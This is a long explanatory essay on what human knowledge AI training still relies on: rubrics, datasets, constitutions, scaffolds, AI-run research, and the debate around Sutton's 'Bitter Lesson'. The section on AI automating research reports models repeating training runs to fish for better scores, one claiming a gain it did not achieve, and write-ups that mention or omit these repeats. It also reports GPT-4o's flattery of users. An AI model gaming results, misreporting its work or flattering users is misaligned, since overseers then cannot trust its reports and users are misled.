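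Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10, which worked best. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with models trained on other rewards. The comparison used 1,000 clinical conversations from HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians.

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | Score of the trained model |
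|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the main comparison, training with rubrics raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% relative to training with a judge given no guidance. This somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because HealthBench also grades with rubrics and the same model served as judge in training and testing. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that need no judge, the gain was 7%.

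The last two rows of the table are too close to rank, so a model could write a rubric about as well as physicians could when given a good answer to work from. Without one, its rubrics were barely better than a reference answer alone. Experts may therefore not need to write the criteria, as long as someone knows the right answer.

The weights mattered little. Training without the category labels gave 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with them, while keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. Clancey and Cooper had similarly found in 1979 that rounding MYCIN's certainty factors hardly changed the drugs it recommended.

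Rubrics can also help when answers can be checked exactly. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in mathematics that uses them to penalize bad reasoning behind correct answers. It also describes a study in which combining rubric rewards with rewards from exact checks worked better than using either alone.

### The market for expertise

Companies now sell this knowledge as datasets. Stanford researchers founded Snorkel AI in 2019, and the company first sold software that reduced the work of labeling data. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* that it switched to selling finished datasets in 2025 and now relies on tens of thousands of experts to write tasks for reinforcement learning. Its rubrics can be several pages long. When two reviewers score the same answer differently, the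 criteria are usually inconsistent, so the company revises them. It also supplies training environments, such as a simulated workstation where a model can practice programming.

In September 2026 Snorkel said its revenue was running at $375 million a year, more than 18 times the rate when the new business started almost a year earlier. The Chinese-language news report *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元* (張, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that each leading AI laboratory spends about $1 billion a year on data from people. At Project Halo's price of $10,000 a page, that would pay for encoding 100,000 pages of textbooks a year. The laboratories still face the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, but they can afford to pay people to supply the knowledge.

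Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, expects that for the foreseeable future all the data laboratories use will involve people and also need automation. He has an obvious interest in people staying involved, but the company's history supports him. Snorkel began by automating people's work and grew fastest after it started hiring experts. Revenue growth doesn't measure how much of the experts' work a model could already do, however, and Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that a model could do some of it.

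### Constitutions and model specifications

Developers use rubrics to grade single answers. Anthropic describes how its models should behave in general in a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI does the same in its Model Spec.

In 2022, Anthropic described its first method of training on such a document. Developers give a model a harmful request, then show it one principle from the constitution and prompt it to criticize its answer and write a better one. They train the model on the better answers. In a second stage, a model uses a principle to choose the better of two answers, and these choices provide the reward for reinforcement learning. People write the principles, and the model produces nearly all the examples of how to apply them.

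The version Anthropic published in January 2026 is more than 20,000 words long and consists mostly of explanations addressed to Claude. Anthropic says Claude uses it to generate several kinds of training data, including conversations where the document is relevant and rankings of possible answers.

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 as guidance for its researchers and the people who rate answers. The document ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of a company that builds on the model, then the user's. OpenAI also trains models directly on written policies, using a method it calls deliberative alignment. A model first answers requests with the relevant policy in the prompt and reasons about how it applies. A judge model that also has the policy selects the best examples. Developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on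 these examples, so it learns to recall the policy by itself. In later reinforcement learning, the judge uses the policy to set the reward.

These documents differ from an expert system's rules mainly because the model interprets them. Suppose a ferry company's chatbot has instructions to discuss only tickets, and a passenger writes, "My husband has gone gray and can't lift his arm." A rule that looks for "chest pain" or "heart attack" would miss this, and its author would have to add another pattern, as with "weather or not". Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should point people to emergency services when somebody's life is at risk, whatever the company's instructions. One sentence is enough because the model has already learned during pretraining what an emergency looks like.

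Anthropic's constitution also states what the company wants without saying how to do it. It contains almost no medical knowledge, so the model has to recognize an emergency and choose its words itself. MYCIN's rules, by contrast, included this knowledge, so a doctor could follow them from the Gram stain to the diagnosis.

However, nobody can trace a model's answer back to a particular sentence in its constitution. A MYCIN developer who changed a rule could rerun a case and see the effect at once. A change to a constitution takes effect only after more training, and the model may apply the new sentence too widely or hardly at all. Deliberative alignment helps a little, because the model often mentions the policy in its reasoning, but that reasoning may not be what determined the answer.

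### Could more data replace them?

Training data supplies some of the content that developers would otherwise have to write down. Nobody has to define "honest" for a model that has read millions of uses of the word. Anthropic's constitution has still got longer as models have improved. The 2023 version was a list of several dozen short principles. The company now thinks that a model that knows the reasons behind a principle will apply it better in cases nobody foresaw.

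Data can't easily replace the choices in these documents, because it also records people doing what the developers don't want. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users and agree with nearly anything they said. The company withdrew the update within days and explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The Model Spec already had a rule against flattery. More data about what users liked had pushed the model away from that rule, and OpenAI decided to keep the rule.

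A developer could instead collect data about what people think the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles, then trained a small model on the result. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. This approach takes some of the drafting away from the company's staff, but somebody still had to decide whom to ask and what to do with principles that divided the public. Surveying more Americans would not have settled whether to include people from other countries.

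### Tools and instructions around the model

A scaffold is the instructions, tools and control code that developers put around a trained model. For a programming agent, it might include commands for editing files, an instruction to reproduce a bug before fixing it, and a loop that runs the tests and returns any failures to the model.

Researchers at Princeton measured the value of such tools in 2024. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18% of 300 real software problems when their SWE-agent gave it special commands for searching, viewing and editing code, and 11% when it had only an ordinary command line. A year later the same group released mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of code that give the model only the command line. Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 65% of a different set of 500 problems using mini-SWE-agent and about 67% using the full SWE-agent. The special commands increased the number of problems solved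 by almost two thirds in the first comparison, while the full SWE-agent increased it by about 3% in the second.

Weak models still gain a lot from scaffolds. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds to help a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, answer questions about what other people know and believe. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.489 by itself. All 72 attempts at a scaffold raised this score, by 0.275 on average, and the best reached 0.912, close to the 0.939 of a reference scaffold based on human ideas. Stronger models gained less from the help, because they had fewer errors to correct and the scaffold could spoil answers that were already right.

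*Code-Guided Reasoning for Small Language Models* (2026) has examples of both effects. For a question about how much a series of numbers fluctuates, a generated program computes the average, the range and the differences between neighboring values before the model answers. These calculations can help a weak model, but some answers from stronger models got worse. Similarly, the captain's opinion about ferry delays was useful after five crossings, but as a fixed rule it was a handicap after 1,000.

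So strong models need fewer instructions about how to solve a problem, but a scaffold can do more than give instructions. In 2025 Anthropic built a research system in which one copy of Claude Opus 4 plans a search and hands parts of it to several copies of a smaller model, working at the same time. The system did 90% better than a single Opus 4 on the company's internal test. It also used far more computation, and Anthropic found on another test that the number of tokens used accounted for most of the differences in performance. This result is good evidence that scaffolds still matter for strong models, but much of the benefit came from letting the system use more computation, which requires little knowledge of the subject it is researching.

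Scaffolds also still affect the way strong models work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) ran five models with different scaffolds on GAIA, a test of everyday research questions. GPT-5 averaged 12.5 actions per question with one scaffold and 2.3 with another. A company that pays for every action will care about this difference even if the answers are equally good.

A ferry company's chatbot cannot learn from training whether there is room on tomorrow's 9:40 crossing. It needs access to the booking system, and someone has to decide whether it may also issue refunds.

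### Who invents the training method?

The methods that train these models are also human knowledge, written down in papers and code. If models could invent better methods, people would lose their most important remaining contribution to how models learn.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tests this directly. The researchers picked a recent method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave two models that had never seen the SDPO paper a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of processor time each, without internet access. Each model had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

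On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and in the same amount of time it achieved 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement, though it claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 wrote that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

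Newer models did better but had an unfair advantage, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without giving credit. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failures. Even when the researchers gave Fable 5 the paper, it did not match the original result. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty, since the models also had trouble carrying out an idea they were given.

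Two models' failure on this one research problem may prove little, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two further cases with a similar outcome. Agents worked for six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the paper's authors graded both results and rejected them.

AI research is getting faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and that it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration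 to AI. On that estimate, the rate would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help, instead of doubling.

Those figures are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmark scores, and 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. And benchmarks tend to use tasks with clear answers, which are the ones reinforcement learning improves most easily.

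A smaller experiment doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, and the researchers' goal was a number anybody could measure.

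Fable 5 was thus a very useful assistant in METR's pilot and a poor independent researcher in Epoch AI's experiment. There is no contradiction in that. Suppose programming and running experiments takes up 60% of a project, and choosing ideas and interpreting results takes the other 40%. If AI makes the first part six times as fast and leaves the second to people, the project takes

$$0.4 + \frac{0.6}{6} = 0.5$$

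of the original time, so research goes twice as fast although people still have all the ideas. But if that division never changed, even instant programming would make research only 2.5 times as fast.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that, on a naive extrapolation, AI could be improving itself without people in less than a year. The Epoch AI results make that look too fast, because AI was still doing part of the work badly in 2026, but they don't show that this weakness will last. Owen and Bye think the equivalent models from a year earlier would have scored far lower, and the leading companies have stronger models that neither experiment included.

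Public records of small improvements show the same division of labor. *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, a LessWrong post, describes a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In 2024, people made one of the biggest advances, a method called Muon that cut training time by 21%. AI helped with four recent improvements. In another case, AI made a calculation used by AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task thought the AI's strategy resembled that of the best people, "but executed better".

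### What shrinks and what doesn't

| What people write | What happens as models improve |
|---|---|
| Instructions on how to solve a problem | Models need fewer, and old ones can get in the way |
| Access to tools and permission to use them | Still needed, with more at stake when a model can do more |
| The wording of rubrics | Models can take over much of it |
| The expert answers behind the rubrics | Experts move on to harder tasks, and spending on them has grown |
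| Statements of how a model should behave | No sign of shrinking so far |
| Research code and tuning | AI is taking over quickly |
| New training methods | Mostly people's work in 2026, though this could change soon |

The entries that shrink mostly contain facts or procedures, which a model can learn from text or by trial and error, while the entries that remain mostly contain decisions. The bicarbonate rubric has both. A model can learn from medical textbooks that correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous, but whoever is responsible for the patients has to decide how many marks to deduct for a dangerous dose.

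## Does general computation always beat built-in knowledge?

Models now learn much of what developers once had to write down. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that this happens repeatedly in AI and that researchers keep failing to expect it. The essay is short and contains no data, but both sides of the dispute over language models still cite it in support.

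### The argument

Sutton starts with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to plan as if that price were fixed, so their main way to improve a program is to add what they know about chess or speech. This always helps at first. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available. By then the added knowledge has made the program complicated and hard to scale up, and its developers are attached to it. A simpler method based on learning or on search, which means trying out many possibilities, then overtakes the program.

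Cheaper computation alone doesn't lead to this conclusion, because a program full of built-in knowledge runs on the same cheaper machines. Suppose C is the amount of computation, as a multiple of today's budget, and two invented methods have the errors

$$E_{\text{general}} = C^{-0.3}, \qquad E_{\text{built-in}} = 0.5\,C^{-0.2}$$

Today the built-in knowledge halves the error. With 32 times the computation, the error is 0.35 for the general method and 0.25 for the method with built-in knowledge. With 1,024 times, both errors are 0.125, and beyond that the general method has the lower error. If computation doubles every two years, reaching that point takes 20 years, so a researcher with a three-year grant would benefit from adding the knowledge. If both exponents were 0.2, the general method would never catch up. Sutton's argument therefore holds only if built-in knowledge slows a method's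 improvement.

His account is fairly accurate as history. In Go, speech recognition and vision, learning did replace most hand-built knowledge. Chess fits less well, since Deep Blue's developers gave it about 8,000 features. His explanation is harder to test, because the winners usually had more data and new ideas as well as more computation. AlphaGo Zero's win over AlphaGo Master comes closest to isolating the effect of human knowledge, since the main difference was that AlphaGo Master started from human games.

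Sutton goes too far in advising researchers to build in only general methods of discovery and leave out their own ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetries. In one comparison of networks for molecules, the designs with more built-in symmetry improved faster as computation grew, the reverse of the example above. A better aim, suggested by a reader commenting on a reply to Sutton, is to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. An exact law of physics does that, but a rule about what makes a chess position good usually doesn't.

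The three Google researchers stressed data in 2009, while Sutton stresses computation and mentions large training sets only in passing. The two usually grow together, but not always. Deep Blue's search used enormous computation and few examples. Google's phrase tables held a great deal of text but involved little computation per sentence. AlphaGo Zero used computation to generate data by playing against itself. Language models need huge amounts of both, and people wrote most of the data.

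### Brooks on where the work went

About a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that AI needs as much human ingenuity as ever, but in different places. For example, people designed convolution so that a network can recognize an object anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this instead would increase the computation required "by many orders of magnitude".

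Researchers ran nearly that test a year later with the Vision Transformer. When trained on enough pictures, it needed less computation than a convolutional network to reach the same accuracy. Brooks had greatly overestimated the computation required, although the transformer kept one part of the older design by applying the same weights to every square of the picture.

Brooks's next example was a stop sign with some tape on it that a network for self-driving cars mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and they can tell red from white in almost any light. A network has to learn this from training pictures that people have collected and labeled. Brooks thinks this work builds in knowledge just as much as programming a color correction would, and he calls it "sleight of hand" not to count it.

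Each leading laboratory reportedly spends about a billion dollars a year on data from people, which supports his claim about the amount of work. But a color correction helps only with color, while people can use the same training method on pictures of road signs or tumors. They still have to supply examples for each subject, but they seldom have to invent a new method.

Brooks also objects that Sutton ignores the cost of computation. He cites computer architects who saw the doubling time for computation on a chip lengthen from one year to twenty. At that rate, the general method in the example above would need 200 years to catch up. Companies got around this by buying many more chips. By outside estimates, the computation behind OpenAI's largest models grew about ninefold a year from 2018 to 2026, fast enough to increase by a factor of 1,024 in a little over three years. Brooks expected the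 cost to make AI impractical, which it hasn't, but he was right that this kind of research would become too expensive for university departments.

### Chips, data and chosen examples

Sutton doesn't explain why he picked chess, Go, speech and vision. Other cases fit his argument less well. Programmers still refine the rules that guide Stockfish's search, and mathematicians check AI-generated proofs with Lean, whose logical rules people wrote. A fair test would list the problems researchers were working on in some early year and follow all of them.

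*Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024) comes closest to a systematic test. Mojtaba Yousefi and Jack Collins had language models score the titles and abstracts of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and found a clear shift toward general learning methods and heavier use of computation. This confirms what researchers chose to work on, but it can't show that the methods won because of computation, and papers about methods that failed seldom reach a conference.

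Sara Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can succeed because it suits the hardware available at the time. Backpropagation was decades old when graphics processors, originally built for video games, made deep networks fast to train. The equivariant networks for physics are at a disadvantage because current processors run them inefficiently. Hooker's argument is compatible with Sutton's claim, which concerns methods that can use the available computation, but it implies that a method that fails to scale on today's chips may not be a bad method.

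Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, replied to Sutton in 2019 that the fewer examples a network has to learn from, the more knowledge people need to build into it. Go is a special case because a program that knows the rules can generate as many games as it has computation for, whereas a hospital can't generate more patients with a rare disease. This is the best of the objections, and the earlier estimates of ferry delays followed the same logic.

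Katherine Bailey, quoted in Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson for AI research?*, accepts the bitter lesson for vision and speech recognition, where the measure of success matches what people want. She objects that "solving intelligence" has no such measure, so more computation may improve a score without bringing anyone closer to the goal.

### Are language models an example?

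In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton recalls that researchers once called search and learning "weak methods" because they used only general principles, and called methods with built-in human knowledge "strong". He thinks the weak methods have won. Patel points out that many people cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to build larger language models, but Sutton disagrees with them.

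He grants that language models use massive computation, but says they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Adding more of that knowledge makes them better, just as it improved hand-built systems at first. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would then be another example of built-in knowledge losing to general computation.

Part of Sutton's case is that a language model learns in pretraining what a person would write next, with no signal of whether the sentence was true or the advice worked. He concludes that it has no real goal and no standard by which its knowledge could be right or wrong. He adds that it isn't surprised in any useful sense, because an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change its parameters. Patel answers that models do notice mistakes halfway through a mathematics problem and start again. Sutton accepts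 that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he regards mathematics as closer to planning than to finding out how the physical world responds.

Patel also asks why a system shouldn't start from a language model and learn from experience afterward. Sutton says this was possible every time, but people always got locked into the human knowledge. AlphaGo is a counterexample, since its team started from human games in 2015 and had dropped them by 2017, with no sign that the earlier success held anyone back.

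### The era of experience

Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, set out the alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect AI systems to act over months or years instead of in short conversations, and to learn from measured results instead of people's judgments of their answers. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. Another of their examples is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and produced about 100 million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof is a weak example of a break with human data, however, because it also began with a language model.

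Results that take years to arrive need a way to learn before the end. Sutton's answer is temporal-difference learning, which he developed in the 1980s. The system keeps an estimate V of how well things will turn out from each situation s. After a step to a new situation s′ with reward r, it corrects the earlier estimate:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[r + V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

Suppose a chess program gives itself a 50% chance of winning, captures a rook and now puts the chance at 70%. The game isn't over, so the reward r is 0. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises to 52%, and the program can immediately become more likely to choose that capture in the same position. Someone building a company over ten years could similarly learn from getting a first customer. A complete agent would also need a way to choose actions, a way to summarize what it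 perceives, and a model of what its actions will lead to. Sutton expects the agent to learn this model from everything it observes, because rewards alone provide too little information.

In July 2026 Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, left Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab in Toronto. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI*, the lab aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about what a brain uses. Brooks complained in 2019 that a self-driving car's computers needed 2,500 watts, so he and Sutton now both want AI that uses less power.

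Oak Lab's first published research concerns noise. Ordinary training corrects every weight with the same step size. If a program predicts ferry delays from the wind and from the last digit of yesterday's ticket sales, it keeps adjusting the weight for the digit, though the digit predicts nothing. Sutton's method, called IDBD, gives each weight its own step size αᵢ:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

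Here δ is the error and xᵢ is the input. The step size grows while successive corrections to a weight point the same way, as they would for the wind, and shrinks when they keep canceling out. In Oak Lab's tests, a version for neural networks found the real pattern amid the noise, while ordinary training did not. The method is still far from competing with language models, and nobody has yet built an agent like the one the company describes.

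Sutton also rejects synthetic data, the usual remedy for a shortage of text. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarizes an interview in which the founders call it "a big mistake". They cite the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations while it works. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…* quotes Sutton as saying that nobody can make synthetic data for other people's minds, and that any simulation of the physical world is "microscopic".

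This argument is convincing when applied to a particular customer's habits or a cluttered kitchen, but it's wrong about mathematics and much of programming, where a checker can test synthetic examples exactly. AlphaGo Zero also trained entirely on simulated games, and it lost nothing by doing so because the rules of Go define the game completely.

Other researchers have made similar bets. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe Silver's new company, in which their firm is investing. The company aims to build a system that discovers everything from its own experience, from basic movements to scientific breakthroughs, without pretraining.

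### Patel's reply

Patel returned to the argument a week or so later in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), first strengthening Sutton's side. Companies use most of a language model's computation to run it for users, and it learns nothing while it runs. Even in reinforcement learning, people provide the tasks and decide which skills a model should practice. A model trained only on text from before 1900 would probably not discover relativity.

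But Patel denies that imitation and reinforcement learning are opposites. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with an episode one token long. The mathematics partly supports this. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the token a person actually wrote, and let ∇ stand for the direction in which training moves the parameters. Imitation follows ∇ log p. If the model instead guessed a token and got a reward of 1 for a match, its expected reward would be p, and training would on average follow

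$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

The direction is the same as in imitation, but the step is only p times as large. When p is 1%, imitation moves the parameters 100 times as far, because the text supplies the right token even if the model would almost never have guessed it. This makes human text a very good starting point for training. It doesn't resolve Sutton's complaint that the reward comes from matching a person and not from anything that happened in the world.

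Patel borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel, which will run out but was needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. Patel expects language models to be the first AI systems with general human-level intelligence, and then to build systems that follow Sutton's vision.

Patel also concedes that language models need far more examples than people do, depend on a limited stock of text and can't learn on the job. He adds that reinforcement learning with a single reward at the end gives them about one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt takes tens of thousands of tokens. One bit is actually the maximum, reached when a model succeeds half the time, and at a success rate of 1% the figure is about 0.08 bits. Patel suggests that models could learn to train themselves on what they have just seen, but says he is unsure whether that would work.

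### The compressor view

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives pretraining a larger role. In November 2026 he wrote that the many methods in modern AI are mostly ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus.

Predicting and compressing are the same task. A program that gives the next token a probability of p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make smaller files. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's code is 1.30 bits per token. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 is 1.10 bits per token, which would make the compressed file 16% smaller. At 1.10 bits per token, 20,000 tokens of code contain about 22,000 bits that the newer model couldn't predict. Much of that is noise, such as the names programmers happen to choose, but it's still far more to learn from than the single bit in a reward.

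On this view, later training mainly brings out what the model learned in pretraining. Pachocki, in *An Alien Mind*, describes how training in 2023 unlocked pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. Raschka similarly argues that pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the tools around it let it apply that knowledge.

The figures only partly fit this. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed from 2023 to late 2025, while the models got much better at reasoning. Either later training added abilities, or pretraining had already produced a great many that went unused. The loss can't be used to tell which, and thezvi objects that a measure of pretraining misses at least half the picture.

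Pachocki and Sutton agree that AI should rely mostly on a simple, general process, but disagree about whether that process can use material produced by people. On this point, Pachocki is closer to the 2009 Google essay than to "The Bitter Lesson".

### Predictions and the record

| Question | Sutton | Patel or Pachocki | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is human text a good start for learning by trial? | No, people get stuck with it | Patel: yes, it makes the first successes possible | Yes in mathematics and programming |
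| What will overtake language models? | Agents that learn from experience | Patel: the same, but language models will get to human level first | Agents without human data lead mainly in games and simulations |
| Will pretraining keep improving? | It will probably reach the limits of human data | Pachocki: another wave of advances could come as early as 2027 | OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026 than in the two years before |
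| Can a model keep learning at work? | Only with fundamentally new methods | Patel: additions to language models might be enough | Neither approach has shown it on a large scale |

Sutton's views have held up worst on discovery. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that he argued in June 2026 that generative AI can't evaluate its own output and is therefore incapable of real discovery. Within four months, OpenAI's models had solved or advanced hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Sutton could fairly answer that much of the evaluation came from proof checkers and from rewards in training, which are closer to his own methods than to imitation. But these systems started from human text, and they did make discoveries.

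overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that important results in mathematics had begun at a loss of around 0.76, and that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, where a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%. But thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Forecasting that the loss will reach 0.70 is therefore much safer than forecasting what a model will then be able to do.

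Sutton's strongest argument is still that language models don't learn on the job. A new employee gets better at the work by doing it, while a language model can use notes and earlier messages but usually has to be retrained or replaced before its underlying skills improve. Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable". He points to continual backpropagation, which resets little-used parts of a network so that it can go on learning. The published experiments mainly test whether networks can keep learning, so they have yet to show that the method cures forgetting.

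### When AI does the engineering

Patel raised the possibility with Sutton that hand-built methods could win once AI systems can do research. Those methods lost partly because the number of researchers grew much more slowly than the amount of computation. With AI researchers, more computation would mean more researchers, and they could work out special methods for every problem. In the example at the start, the factor of 0.5 would keep falling as computation grew, and the general method might never catch up.

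Sutton was doubtful, because AlphaZero had improved by dropping outside expertise. But he also called the lesson an observation about 70 years of research that needn't hold for the next 70. One early sign of what Patel described is the AI-written code that sped up one of AlphaFold's calculations. That code is as specialized as anything in XCON, but it is still consistent with Sutton's essay, since he wanted the search for good approximations to be done "by our methods, not by us".
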